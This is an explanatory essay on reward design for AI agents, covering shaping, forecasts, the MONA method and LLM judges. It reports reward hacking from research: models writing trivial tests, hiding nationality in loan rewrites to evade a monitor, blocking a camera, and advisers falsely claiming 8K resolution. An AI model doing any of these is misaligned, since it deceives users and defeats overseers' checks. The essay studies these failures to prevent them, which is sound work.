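In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert compared several rewards on a problem with 100 agents. Each agent decided whether to include its inaccurate measuring device in a set, and the aim was to bring the set's average error as close to zero as possible. They ran each method 1,000 times, for 200 steps each. Agents rewarded with the team's score had difficulty learning. Comparing each agent's action with the average over its possible actions, as advantage does, worked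 best. A simple search that kept any random change that helped did better than the team's score but worse than the best method, and the gap between the search and the best method grew to a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices.

The average is harder to compute than a fixed default because it requires the team's utility for every action the agent might have taken. Tumer and Wolpert could calculate these utilities with a formula, but an overseer of office assistants would have to estimate outcomes that never happened.

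Difference rewards also don't guarantee the best result for the team. If two assistants would get a bulk discount only by both switching to the same supplier, neither gains by switching alone, so both may keep their current suppliers. The rewards don't add up to the team's utility either. When two assistants independently catch the same false $10,000 invoice, each gets no reward, since the other would have caught it anyway.

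### When the agent can move the reference

An agent's earlier actions can affect the situations it meets later, and therefore the references its later actions are compared against. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Because the reward compared each position with the one before, the agent could earn it repeatedly by riding away and then approaching again.

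Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a row of four positions in front of a goal. Each step earns -1, except the last one, which reaches the goal and earns 100. Going straight to the goal from the far end earns -3 + 100 = 97. If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal before the last, the direct route earns 106. But a step forward and a step back together earn 2 - 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. After 107 repetitions it has earned more than it would have on the direct route, and it still has no reason to finish.

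If the agent also loses 3 for each step back, going back and forth earns 2 - 4 = -2, exactly as it did without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general theorem. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each situation. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, add to its reward

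F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

This is because, with γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when F is summed over a sequence of steps, as the utilities did in the sum for the regret. The agent therefore earns nothing extra by going in a loop. Klassen's slides show that Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a. V(s) falls by the same amount, so all advantages stay the same.

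Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the builder knows more about the environment, any added reward without this form may make a bad policy optimal. Later work extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended it to several agents, showing that potential-based rewards don't change the Nash equilibria, the situations in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

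A potential can still speed up learning. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid on which each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get a rough estimate of the number of moves left, and set the potential to minus that number. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several common algorithms, such a reward has the same effect as starting the agent with better initial estimates of Q.

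The assistant could get into a loop like the bicycle's if the overseer compared its actions with doing nothing. Suppose the firm has a standing order for paper. Cancelling and renewing it costs $2 in clerical work, and each day's delay in renewing it costs another $50. Compared with doing nothing, cancelling earns -$2, because the overseer expects a sensible assistant to renew the order at once, and renewing it then earns +$50. These rewards add up to $48, so an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards has an incentive to keep cancelling and renewing the order, even though the firm loses $2 each time.

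Comparing with the best available action removes the incentive to repeat this loop. Cancelling still earns -$2, but renewing earns 0, because a good assistant would renew in that situation. The rewards now add up to the firm's actual loss. This comparison is a case of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the best total reward still achievable from each situation. Each action therefore earns minus the regret it causes.

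A builder who can't get an expert reference can still use "do nothing", but only as a baseline. The training process then credits the decision to cancel with everything that later happens to the firm, minus a reference fixed before the agent acted. That credit doesn't include the $50, because the $50 came from the reference for a later decision.

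## Counting long-term consequences

An overseer who compares two actions has to decide how much of the future to count. If the assistant chooses between two suppliers, the choice may affect late deliveries, price rises and occasional disputes over several years. For distant effects, the only real approach Christiano sees is to include in the reward the overseer's forecast of the outcome and a judgement of how good that outcome would be. He argues that rewarding the agent with the firm's profits as they arrive, and letting the algorithm work out which decisions produced them, fails for these effects because no agent can learn about consequences 40 years away by waiting for them.

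### Why waiting doesn't work

Even a one-year wait makes the results noisy and late. Suppose a friendlier reply to a supplier raises the firm's profit over the next year by $50, while yearly profits vary by about $20,000 for unrelated reasons. The builder would need about 160,000 years of data before the noise in the average shrank to $50. A builder with many customers could collect the data in parallel, but the first results would still arrive a year after the first email, and by then the network would have gone through hundreds of updates.

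Training methods often avoid waiting for long-term consequences by using a discount factor γ below 1, which compounds at every step. If the assistant makes 100 decisions a day and γ is 0.999, a $10,000 loss one year later counts for less than a billionth of a cent. At an annual interest rate of 5%, the owner would value the same loss at about $9,500 today. An overseer who forecasts the loss can apply the owner's own rate, so γ no longer has to represent anyone's preferences.

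The drawback, according to Christiano, is that the overseer's competence limits the agent's. If the overseer can't tell that a cheap supplier is close to bankruptcy, training won't teach the assistant to avoid that supplier, even if the network could have learned to spot the signs. The agent is limited by what the overseer can evaluate, which is usually more than the overseer could have come up with.

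He suggests two ways to raise it. First, the overseer can watch the action's short-term consequences before scoring it, since any data that training could use is also available to the overseer. For example, a month of deliveries makes the next three years easier to predict. The second, longer-term idea is to treat good reasoning as a short-term task that people can judge, train systems on that task, and then let them reason for longer than any person would.

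### Who makes the later decisions

A forecast also depends on who acts next. Suppose the assistant can sign the firm up for a trial subscription that saves $100 but renews for $500 unless the assistant cancels it within a month. Doing without the trial is worth $0. The difference between the two then depends on how reliably the assistant will cancel:

| Assumed to act after the sign-up | Chance of cancelling | Trial minus no trial |
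|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 60% | -$100 |
| An aligned system of the same ability | 90% | +$50 |
| An optimal policy | 100% | +$100 |

The sign changes at 80%, so two overseers who agree about every price can still disagree about whether to reward the sign-up.

If the overseer assumes that the current policy will make the later decisions, as in the ordinary advantage, the reward suits the assistant as it is now, and the assistant learns to decline trials. But it gets no practice at cancelling, so it may never become reliable enough for trials to be worthwhile. If the overseer instead assumes an aligned system, as in the regret calculation, or an optimal one, the assistant learns to sign up, and the $500 counts against the later decision as a penalty for forgetting. This teaches the assistant to cancel, but the firm loses an average of $100 per trial while it learns, and keeps losing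 money if the network can't learn to keep track of dates. The optimistic assumption therefore makes sense for small, frequent decisions on which the agent is still improving, while the current policy's record is a better guide for a decision like signing a five-year lease.

### Counting a consequence twice

When the reward includes a forecast, adding up rewards over several steps can count the same consequence more than once. Suppose the assistant negotiates with a supplier over three emails. After the first email the overseer expects a saving of $100, after the second $200, and the third closes the deal at $300. If the reward for each email is the overseer's current forecast, the rewards add up to $600 for a saving of $300. Each extra email that leaves the forecast at $200 adds another $200, so the assistant gets the most reward by never closing the deal.

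Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the result. They call the error conflating means with ends, because the agent is rewarded for reaching a state that is useful only for what it leads to. Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, which has a reward of -1. From there, the agent can either stay or take one more step to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

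With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns -1 per step, the worst possible average. If the builder gets every reward right except that the instrumental goal gives M/20 = 5, going round earns 105/102 = 1.03 per step, while staying earns 5. The agent then stays at the instrumental goal forever, although the terminal goal still gives 20 times as much, because reaching it means going back to the common state for about 100 steps.

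The proofs in the extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), give the exact condition. If the other two rewards are correct, the agent stays whenever the reward for the instrumental goal is more than εM/(1 + ε). In this example, the threshold is 0.99, which is less than 1% of M.

A forecast easily exceeds this threshold. The instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal, so its value (the total reward expected from there on, relative to the average) is 97 higher than that of the common state. A reward made up of 97% true reward and 3% value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, traps the agent if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

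Overseers can cause this error unintentionally. Suppose people compare single steps by the reward each step brings plus the value of where it ends, but the builder fits a model assuming that they compared only the rewards. With enough comparisons, the learned reward equals that sum, apart from a constant. With ε = 0.01, optimising the learned reward traps the agent for any M above about 1.01.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end those rewards, so the therapist might keep having the patient resist for short periods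 and never move on to longer ones. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect trouble wherever a rewarding state is hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding one is easy to revisit. The assistant's negotiation has both features, since a deal closes once and a promising exchange of emails can go on for months.

One remedy is to learn rewards and state values separately. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a model that scores each stretch of behaviour by adding the rewards within it to the value of its final state, and estimates both from people's choices. The builder can then train the agent on the rewards alone, but training must again wait for distant consequences to occur.

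### Paying for changes in the forecast

The overseer could instead reward each action for the change it makes in the forecast. In the negotiation, each email would earn $100, and the rewards would add up to the $300 saved. An email that didn't change the forecast would earn nothing.

That forecast included savings already made, whereas the value in the three-state example covers only what is still to come. Paying for changes in this value alone therefore isn't enough. The gains and losses cancel over a round, so every policy averages 0 and the agent has no reason to pursue the terminal goal. The overseer also has to pay the reward received at each step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the averages per step are:

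| Reward paid | Going round | Staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | -1 |
| True reward, but 5 at the instrumental goal | 1.03 | 5 |
| Level of the value (common state = 0) | 1.92 | 97.06 |
| Change in value only | 0 | 0 |
| True reward plus change in value | 0.97 | -1 |

The last of these rewards removes the trap and also speeds up learning. With the true reward, an agent that moves from the instrumental goal to the terminal one first loses 1, then gets 100 a step later. When the change in value is added, every move on the round immediately earns 0.97 on average, and staying at the instrumental goal earns -1.

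This is potential-based shaping with the optimal value as the potential, as in the comparison with the best available action. If V\* and Q\* stand for V and Q under an optimal policy, the shaped reward, averaged over the situations s′ that the action may lead to, is

E[ r + γV\*(s′) - V\*(s) ] = Q\*(s, a) - V\*(s) = A\*(s, a)

A\* is called the optimal advantage, and it equals minus the regret of the action. The shaping theorem implies that using A\* as the reward preserves the optimal policies, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove this more directly in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The best action in any situation has an optimal advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. No policy can therefore total more than 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by always taking a best action. Since the best possible future is worth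 0 from every situation, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, and an agent can act optimally by looking only one step ahead.

The proof is about optimal policies and doesn't cover an agent that keeps making mistakes. In the subscription example, signing up has an optimal advantage of 0, declining has -$100, and forgetting to cancel has -$500. With γ = 0, the agent considers only its immediate reward, so it signs up. With γ close to 1, it also takes into account the chance that it will forget to cancel. If that chance is 40%, it expects about -$200 from signing up, so it declines, which is the better choice for the firm.

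### When the advantage is only an estimate

Nobody knows A\* exactly, but Knox and colleagues argue that builders often learn an estimate of it without realising. In the usual method of learning from human preferences, people see two short stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. The builder assumes that they compared the rewards earned within each stretch. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task in which every step earns a reward of -1. Two stretches of two steps each have the same total of -2, but one leads towards the goal and the other away from it. The usual assumption implies that people are equally likely to pick either. They probably prefer the first, which has a regret of 0, to the second, which has a regret of 4 (two wasted steps and two more to make up for them). If people choose by regret, the function the builder fits approximates the optimal advantage, and the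 builder then treats it as an ordinary reward.

This would be harmless if the estimates were exact, but Knox and colleagues find that errors in learned estimates matter when the highest estimate in some situation isn't 0. They also find that the damage depends on how much reward the agent can collect by going in a loop. Suppose the assistant can place an order, which has an optimal advantage of 0, or first ask the supplier an unnecessary question, which costs 2 cents. The learned function overestimates both by 5 cents, so ordering earns 5 cents and asking earns 3. An agent that picks the action with the higher estimate places the order. But an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards keeps asking questions, because each one earns another 3 cents and leaves it free to order later.

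Marklund and colleagues report that in Knox's experiments, agents that maximised such learned rewards performed poorly in a set of tasks with a definite end. Knox and colleagues think the practice can still work decently if the builder deals with this kind of error. They prefer to choose the action with the highest estimated advantage, which is correct in principle and needs no further training. This is easy when there are four possible moves on a grid, but the assistant can't compare every possible email, so it needs a trained policy to propose some.

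Forecasting errors do less harm if the overseer forecasts the value of each situation and gives the agent the usual reward plus the change in forecast value. If the overseer overestimates the instrumental goal by 50, the agent gains an extra 50 when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, and each step spent there still earns -1. The errors cancel only if the overseer uses the same forecast both times. If the overseer valued the instrumental goal at 100 whenever the agent entered it and at 97 whenever the agent left, each step spent staying there would earn 3 - 1 = 2, and the agent would be trapped again.

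The errors cancel only because the agent adds up its rewards. If training treats every email as a separate task, no later reward corrects for a wrong forecast. Knox and colleagues point out that developers have trained ChatGPT and other chat models this way, learning rewards from conversations but crediting each answer only with its own reward. This would ignore the rest of the conversation if the raters had scored only an answer's immediate merits. But if their preferences reflected regret, the reward already includes the answer's later consequences, so adding later rewards is unnecessary.

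### Approval in place of outcomes

Another reason to train on single steps is that an agent credited for later rewards can learn to take an early action whose only use is to make a later score easier to obtain. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action on its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't affect the action's training. An agent can still learn long-term plans, but only those in which each step looks good to the overseer.

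Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model graded the tests for correctness and validity, but not for whether they covered the whole problem, and the program's reward depended on how many tests it passed. They ran each method ten times. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivial, and programs that did little more than pass them. It earned a higher measured reward than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

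In the second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and used the difference in its later decisions. It scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its score.

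The third task was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole, for a reward of 1, minus 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. Agents trained over long horizons learned to do this, while those trained one step at a time didn't. Adding noise to the approval scores made one-step training less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, agents trained at some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera. A builder can therefore lengthen the horizon somewhat where the overseer forecasts badly.

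The first two experiments are better evidence about removing credit for later rewards than about the quality of human forecasts, because the approval in them was only a grade for the tests or a penalty for mentioning nationality. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked why the one-step agent didn't write trivial tests too, since those are also correct. Lindner thought that the grading model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, and said that his team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to write bad tests, but the agent has an incentive to write good ones only if the overseer prefers them.

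MONA also doesn't stop the agent from gaming its reward within a single step. The agent can write a program that passes its tests by listing the expected answers, or an email to the owner that exaggerates a saving. Filan raised a related objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, that an overseer who approves of an action has to imagine where it will lead, and the imagined future can be just as misleading as a manipulated real one. If the AI is writing a book, the overseer may approve of the first paragraph because they picture a book that sells well, and not notice that the book they are picturing is propaganda. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval, but argue that builders can detect and prevent deception within one step more easily than a scheme spread over many.

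### Feedback after simulated consequences

Training on immediate human feedback has this weakness, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much harm it does. They trained Llama models to advise customers choosing among three products. A larger Llama model played the customers and judged the advice. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. Utility was 0 for a customer who bought nothing and -1 for one whose purchase lacked a required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying a suitable television for $1,000 when another cost $800 gave 0.8.

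When the simulated customers rated the advice straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their actual utility fell below zero. The model had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Liang and colleagues then had another model simulate what happened after the purchase, and the customers gave their ratings only after seeing the result. With this feedback, utility rose during training and ended above zero. In an online study with real people, advisers trained this way improved participants' utility and satisfaction.

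The simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. An adviser can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, but it can't change a simulation that doesn't treat its claims as evidence about the product. Someone still has to do the forecasting, though, and that is harder for some questions than others. It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, but simulating three years with a new supplier requires the same knowledge that the overseer lacked.

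Farquhar and colleagues are wary of feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones. In a variant of the loan task, they scored each rewritten application by passing it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the copy's decision. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later behaviour, but it learned to signal nationality through the tone of the text, and the fixed copy responded to the signal. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on what follows from it.

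This conflicts with Christiano's suggestion that the overseer watch the short-term consequences first, but the two experiments differ in what counted as a good outcome. In the shopping task, the outcome score measured what the customer wanted. In the loan task, it rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers didn't want, so a more accurate view of the outcome made the problem worse. Hindsight therefore helps when the overseer can recognise a good result but can't predict it, and the agent can't tamper with the evidence. A month of supplier invoices meets both conditions, unlike a month of savings reports written by the assistant.

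### What approval costs

The main objection to training on approval is that it gives up good strategies that nobody would have approved in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

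Farquhar and colleagues reply that the comparison with Go makes ordinary training look better than it is. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a winning move is good even if nobody understands it. When the reward is flawed, a strategy that nobody understands may score well because it is good or because it exploits the flaw, and people often can't tell which. Giving up both kinds of strategy can be worthwhile if the bad ones are dangerous enough. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't think the risks from current systems justified this, and they recommended better monitoring instead. They proposed MONA for later systems that could learn to evade the monitors.

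A builder can reduce this disadvantage by putting more resources into forecasting long-term consequences. Approval can come from prediction markets or whole research projects, since the overseer doesn't have to produce it while the agent is working. The agent can also explain its proposal before the overseer scores it, although this gives it another chance to mislead the overseer within a single step.

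Some of the disadvantage remains, because people often know that something works without knowing why. The firm's owner may have noticed that customers who get a handwritten note tend to order again, without being able to explain it. An overseer who approves only of actions whose benefits they can explain would reject the notes. Christiano considers this kind of knowledge too important to leave out, but he points out that using it is also risky. If the overseer approves of an action because similar actions have worked before, the approval depends on past measurements of success, and the agent may again be rewarded for actions that only appear successful when measured.

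## Measuring the difference between two actions

After choosing a reference action and a horizon, an overseer still has to measure how much better the agent's action is. Estimating the utility of each action separately and subtracting works poorly when the true difference is small compared with the errors in the estimates. Christiano gives the example of a cup of coffee. An overseer could estimate how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks it and how happy she will be if she doesn't, then take the difference. But each estimate depends on her health, her job and much else that the overseer can only guess at. The coffee matters so little by comparison that the result consists mostly of the errors in the two estimates.

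Say that Alice's happiness will be 101 with the coffee and 100 without it, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The variances of independent errors add up, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the overseer ranks the two actions correctly with probability

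Φ(1 / 14.1) = 0.53

This is only slightly better than chance. If the overseer instead directly estimates the difference the coffee makes, with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the probability is Φ(1) = 0.84.

Repetition can make up for noise, but slowly, because averaging n independent judgments divides the standard deviation only by √n:

| Chance of a correct ranking | Direct comparisons needed | Pairs of separate scores needed |
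|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1 | 200 |
| 97.7% | 4 | 800 |
| 99.9% | 9 | 1,800 |

Scoring takes two estimates for each pair, so it needs 400 times as many judgments as comparing. Repetition also has a limit, since it helps only with errors that change from one judgment to the next. If the overseer wrongly believes that one cup will ruin Alice's sleep, asking again won't help.

Subtracting does not in itself reduce this noise. An overseer who subtracts a separately estimated reference doubles the variance of the reward, from 100 to 200, while subtracting a fixed 100.5 would leave it at 100. What helps is making the two errors similar. If each score has a standard deviation of σ and the errors have a correlation of c, then

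variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 - c)

With σ = 10, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1 when c = 0.995. Someone who compares the two futures directly gets a similar effect by making the same assumptions about Alice's health and job in both.

### The comparison function

Christiano suggests that the overseer give such judgments as a comparison function C(a, b), which measures how much better action a is than action b. The function must satisfy C(a, b) = -C(b, a), so if ordering from a local supplier is $2 better than ordering online, then ordering online is $2 worse. When the overseer's preferences fit a utility function u, C(a, b) equals u(a) - u(b). C(a, b) can serve as the reward when a is the agent's action and b is the reference.

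Raw judgments often break this rule, because people and models may favour whichever option comes first. The overseer can repair them by making each judgment J in both orders and setting

C(a, b) = ( J(a, b) - J(b, a) ) / 2

If a is $2 better than b, but being listed first adds $3 to an option's estimated value, then J(a, b) is 5 and J(b, a) is 1, so C(a, b) is 2, the true difference.

Christiano also thinks that scores must meet two conflicting requirements. They must be sensitive enough to reward small improvements, but consistent enough that a score means the same thing every time. On a scale from 0 to 1 that has to cover the $10,000 payment, saving one cent on envelopes is worth 0.000001. Nobody scores that finely, and if the overseer rounds the scores, the agent has no incentive to save the cent. An overseer who compares two envelope orders doesn't need a scale that also covers the payment.

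The proposal assumes that the error in a comparison grows with the size of the difference between the actions, not with the size of the totals. Christiano presents this as a hope. It is plausible for two boxes of envelopes, because the firm's other prospects are the same whichever box arrives. It is much less plausible for two actions that are about equally good for unrelated reasons. An advertising campaign may be only $10 better than a repair to the delivery van, but the overseer can't know that without estimating the benefits of both. The actions therefore need to share most of their consequences, which is a reason to choose a reference close to what the agent did.

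Even where the assumption holds, errors can be large when the difference between the actions is large. An overseer who is typically off by 10% of the difference is off by a tenth of a cent on the envelopes and by $1,000 on the payment.

### How accurately people compare and score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on a reward function fitted to people's comparisons. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in the robotics tasks. The paper also reports that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but it gives no figures for this.

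They did measure how well a network learns from each kind of feedback. In one variant, a program gave the network the true total reward of each clip instead of comparisons between clips. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to fit. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. Since the program gave both kinds of feedback without error, the experiment didn't test whether people are more accurate when they compare clips.

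The clips also mostly started from different situations, so a rater might prefer one for its starting position rather than for what the agent did. People make some mistakes even when the difference is extreme, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which reverses 5% of clear comparisons. If an overseer answered at random this often when the true difference was $10,000, the reward would average $9,000 with a standard deviation of about $4,400. Such lapses shrink every clear difference by the same 10% on average, so the trade-offs between decisions stay the same, but training needs more data.

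In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) recruited 100 people for each of seven tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly assigned each person one of two versions. One version asked for numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The other showed the questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers converted the numbers into the same kind of rankings that the paired questions produced.

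| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
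| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no right answer, so their figures show how often people disagreed. If people compared two things by scoring each and picking the higher score, both columns of errors would be about the same. But for distances, rankings derived from the numbers people gave were almost random, while people who only had to compare distances were right 83% of the time.

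However, a comparison contains less information than a numerical score, so fewer errors don't guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues took the answers of five people from each group, estimated the true quantities from them, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error than scores did for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores had a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but this is practically a tie because the errors varied far more than that between repetitions. The researchers had rescaled both sets of estimates to fit a known range. Answers about which pair of cities is further apart can't alone show whether the distances are 100 or 1,000 miles, and a reward needs a unit for the same reason.

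Shah and colleagues also proved that the better method depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, not on the number of judgments or items. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) restates the condition. But the constants in the 2014 theorem leave a wide range of noise levels for which it doesn't establish which method is better. Even in the most favourable case, where the items are nearly equal, it can guarantee that comparisons are better only if scores are at least about nine times as noisy, and that scores are better only if their noise is below about 1.4% of the noise in comparisons. The researchers' more useful practical advice is to collect a few judgments of each kind on cases with known answers and see which are less noisy. A builder of the assistant could use old orders whose results the firm already knows.

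### Language models as judges

Language models do the judging in much of current training. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pointwise judging, in which the model scores one answer at a time, from pairwise judging, in which it picks the better of two, and from listwise judging. The findings of Shah's group about people don't apply straightforwardly to these models.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge answers both by comparing pairs and by scoring each answer from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the answer that the judge had rejected. The rewrites were more assertive, longer and more elaborate, or more flattering, but were meant to keep the same content. The judges' preferences changed in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers again, but in only 9% when they scored them. The figures were similar for all three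 kinds of rewriting.

In another test, both answers followed every formatting instruction in the prompt, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave the two answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but when comparing them directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a correct answer with one that broke some of the instructions. Scoring and comparison both usually identified the better answer until the researchers made the worse one more assertive. The scores then hardly changed, but the comparisons became much less accurate, even though the judges had instructions to ignore length and consider only formatting.

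These results conflict with Christiano's assumption, because the judges reported a difference where none existed. They also show why low noise isn't enough. A judge might compare the earlier actions, worth 101 and 100, with a standard deviation of 1 but give 2 extra points to whichever reply sounds more confident. If the worse reply sounds more confident, the judge rates it 1 point better on average and ranks the pair correctly only 16% of the time. Averaging four comparisons reduces that to 2%. The very noisy separate scores ranked the pair correctly 53% of the time, and averaging repeated scores improves that. An agent trained against the biased judge will learn to sound confident.

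Judging each pair of answers in both orders, as Tripathi and colleagues did, cancels a preference for the first position but not a preference for confident or long answers, which applies in either position. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models partly because these had a strong position bias and did not expose the probabilities needed to combine the results from the two orders.

The advantage of scoring may be smaller on other tasks. A judge can check whether an answer follows a formatting instruction without seeing a second answer, but it has no such checklist for whether a reply to a bereaved customer is tactful. All four judges were models from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Scoring also has its own biases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias in judges that score against a rubric. The two methods can also be combined. *Counterfactual Pairwise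 Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses pairs to improve judges that score single answers.

Tripathi and colleagues recommend scores for tasks such as following instructions or getting facts right. A judge could check each of the assistant's emails alone for the correct amount and bank details, and compare only those that pass. Confident wording could then influence the choice between two acceptable emails, but an email with the wrong account number would be rejected before the comparison.

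### When only one of the actions happens

An action is easier to evaluate after seeing its results, but the firm can usually take only one of the two actions. If the assistant orders from supplier A, nobody finds out how supplier B would have performed. In Christiano's example, the overseer sees how Alice's afternoon goes after the coffee and has to guess how it would have gone without the coffee. Christiano expects this to increase the variance of the comparison, but notes that reinforcement learning already has to handle this kind of variance.

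How much it increases depends on how the overseer uses the outcome. Suppose A is $20 better than B, and there is a 10% chance of a port strike that would cost the firm $500 with either supplier. Before the order, the overseer's forecast for B includes an expected strike loss of $50. If the overseer compares A's actual result with this forecast, A looks $70 better when there is no strike and $430 worse when there is one. The average is 0.9 × $70 - 0.1 × $430 = $20, which is correct, but the standard deviation is $150. An overseer who sees whether there is a strike, and realises that a strike would have delayed B's delivery too, gets $20 every time.

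The overseer must be careful about what to carry over from one action to the other. If a delivery is late because of a strike, the overseer learns something about B, but not if it is late because A mislaid the order. Assuming that B would have mislaid it too removes the difference that the reward should measure.

### Running both actions in a simulator

When the builder can copy the situation, the overseer no longer has to guess the difference between the two actions. If the assistant's task is to reorganise a spreadsheet, the builder can make two copies of the file and try one action on each. For actions that involve other people, the builder needs a simulator that can start twice from the same state.

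Two simulated runs will still differ by luck. In the earlier example of a friendlier reply that raises yearly profit by $50, profits varied by about $20,000 for unrelated reasons. With independent runs, the builder would need 320,000 pairs to reduce the standard deviation of the average difference to $50. A standard remedy is to use the same random numbers in both runs, so that the same strikes happen and the same customers place orders. If this raises the correlation between the two profits to 0.9999, the variance of the difference, 2σ²(1 - c), corresponds to a standard deviation of about $283 per pair, and the builder needs only 32 pairs to reach $50.

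The two runs can still end up using different random numbers for the same event. If the friendlier reply prompts one extra email from the supplier, a program that draws all its random numbers from one sequence will use the next number for that email, and every later event will get a different number from its counterpart in the other run. Giving each source of chance its own sequence, one for strikes and another for orders, avoids this. Shared random numbers also don't correct errors in the simulator. If simulated suppliers respond to flattery more than real ones do, 32 pairs of runs will give a precise but wrong estimate.

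### Restarting in the middle of an answer

Restarting is easy when the task consists only of writing text, because the state is just the text so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this to measure the value of single steps in mathematical reasoning. This avoids a drawback of GRPO, which gives every part of an answer the same credit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the example of a proof, where the choice of lemmas may matter more than words that only make a sentence grammatical.

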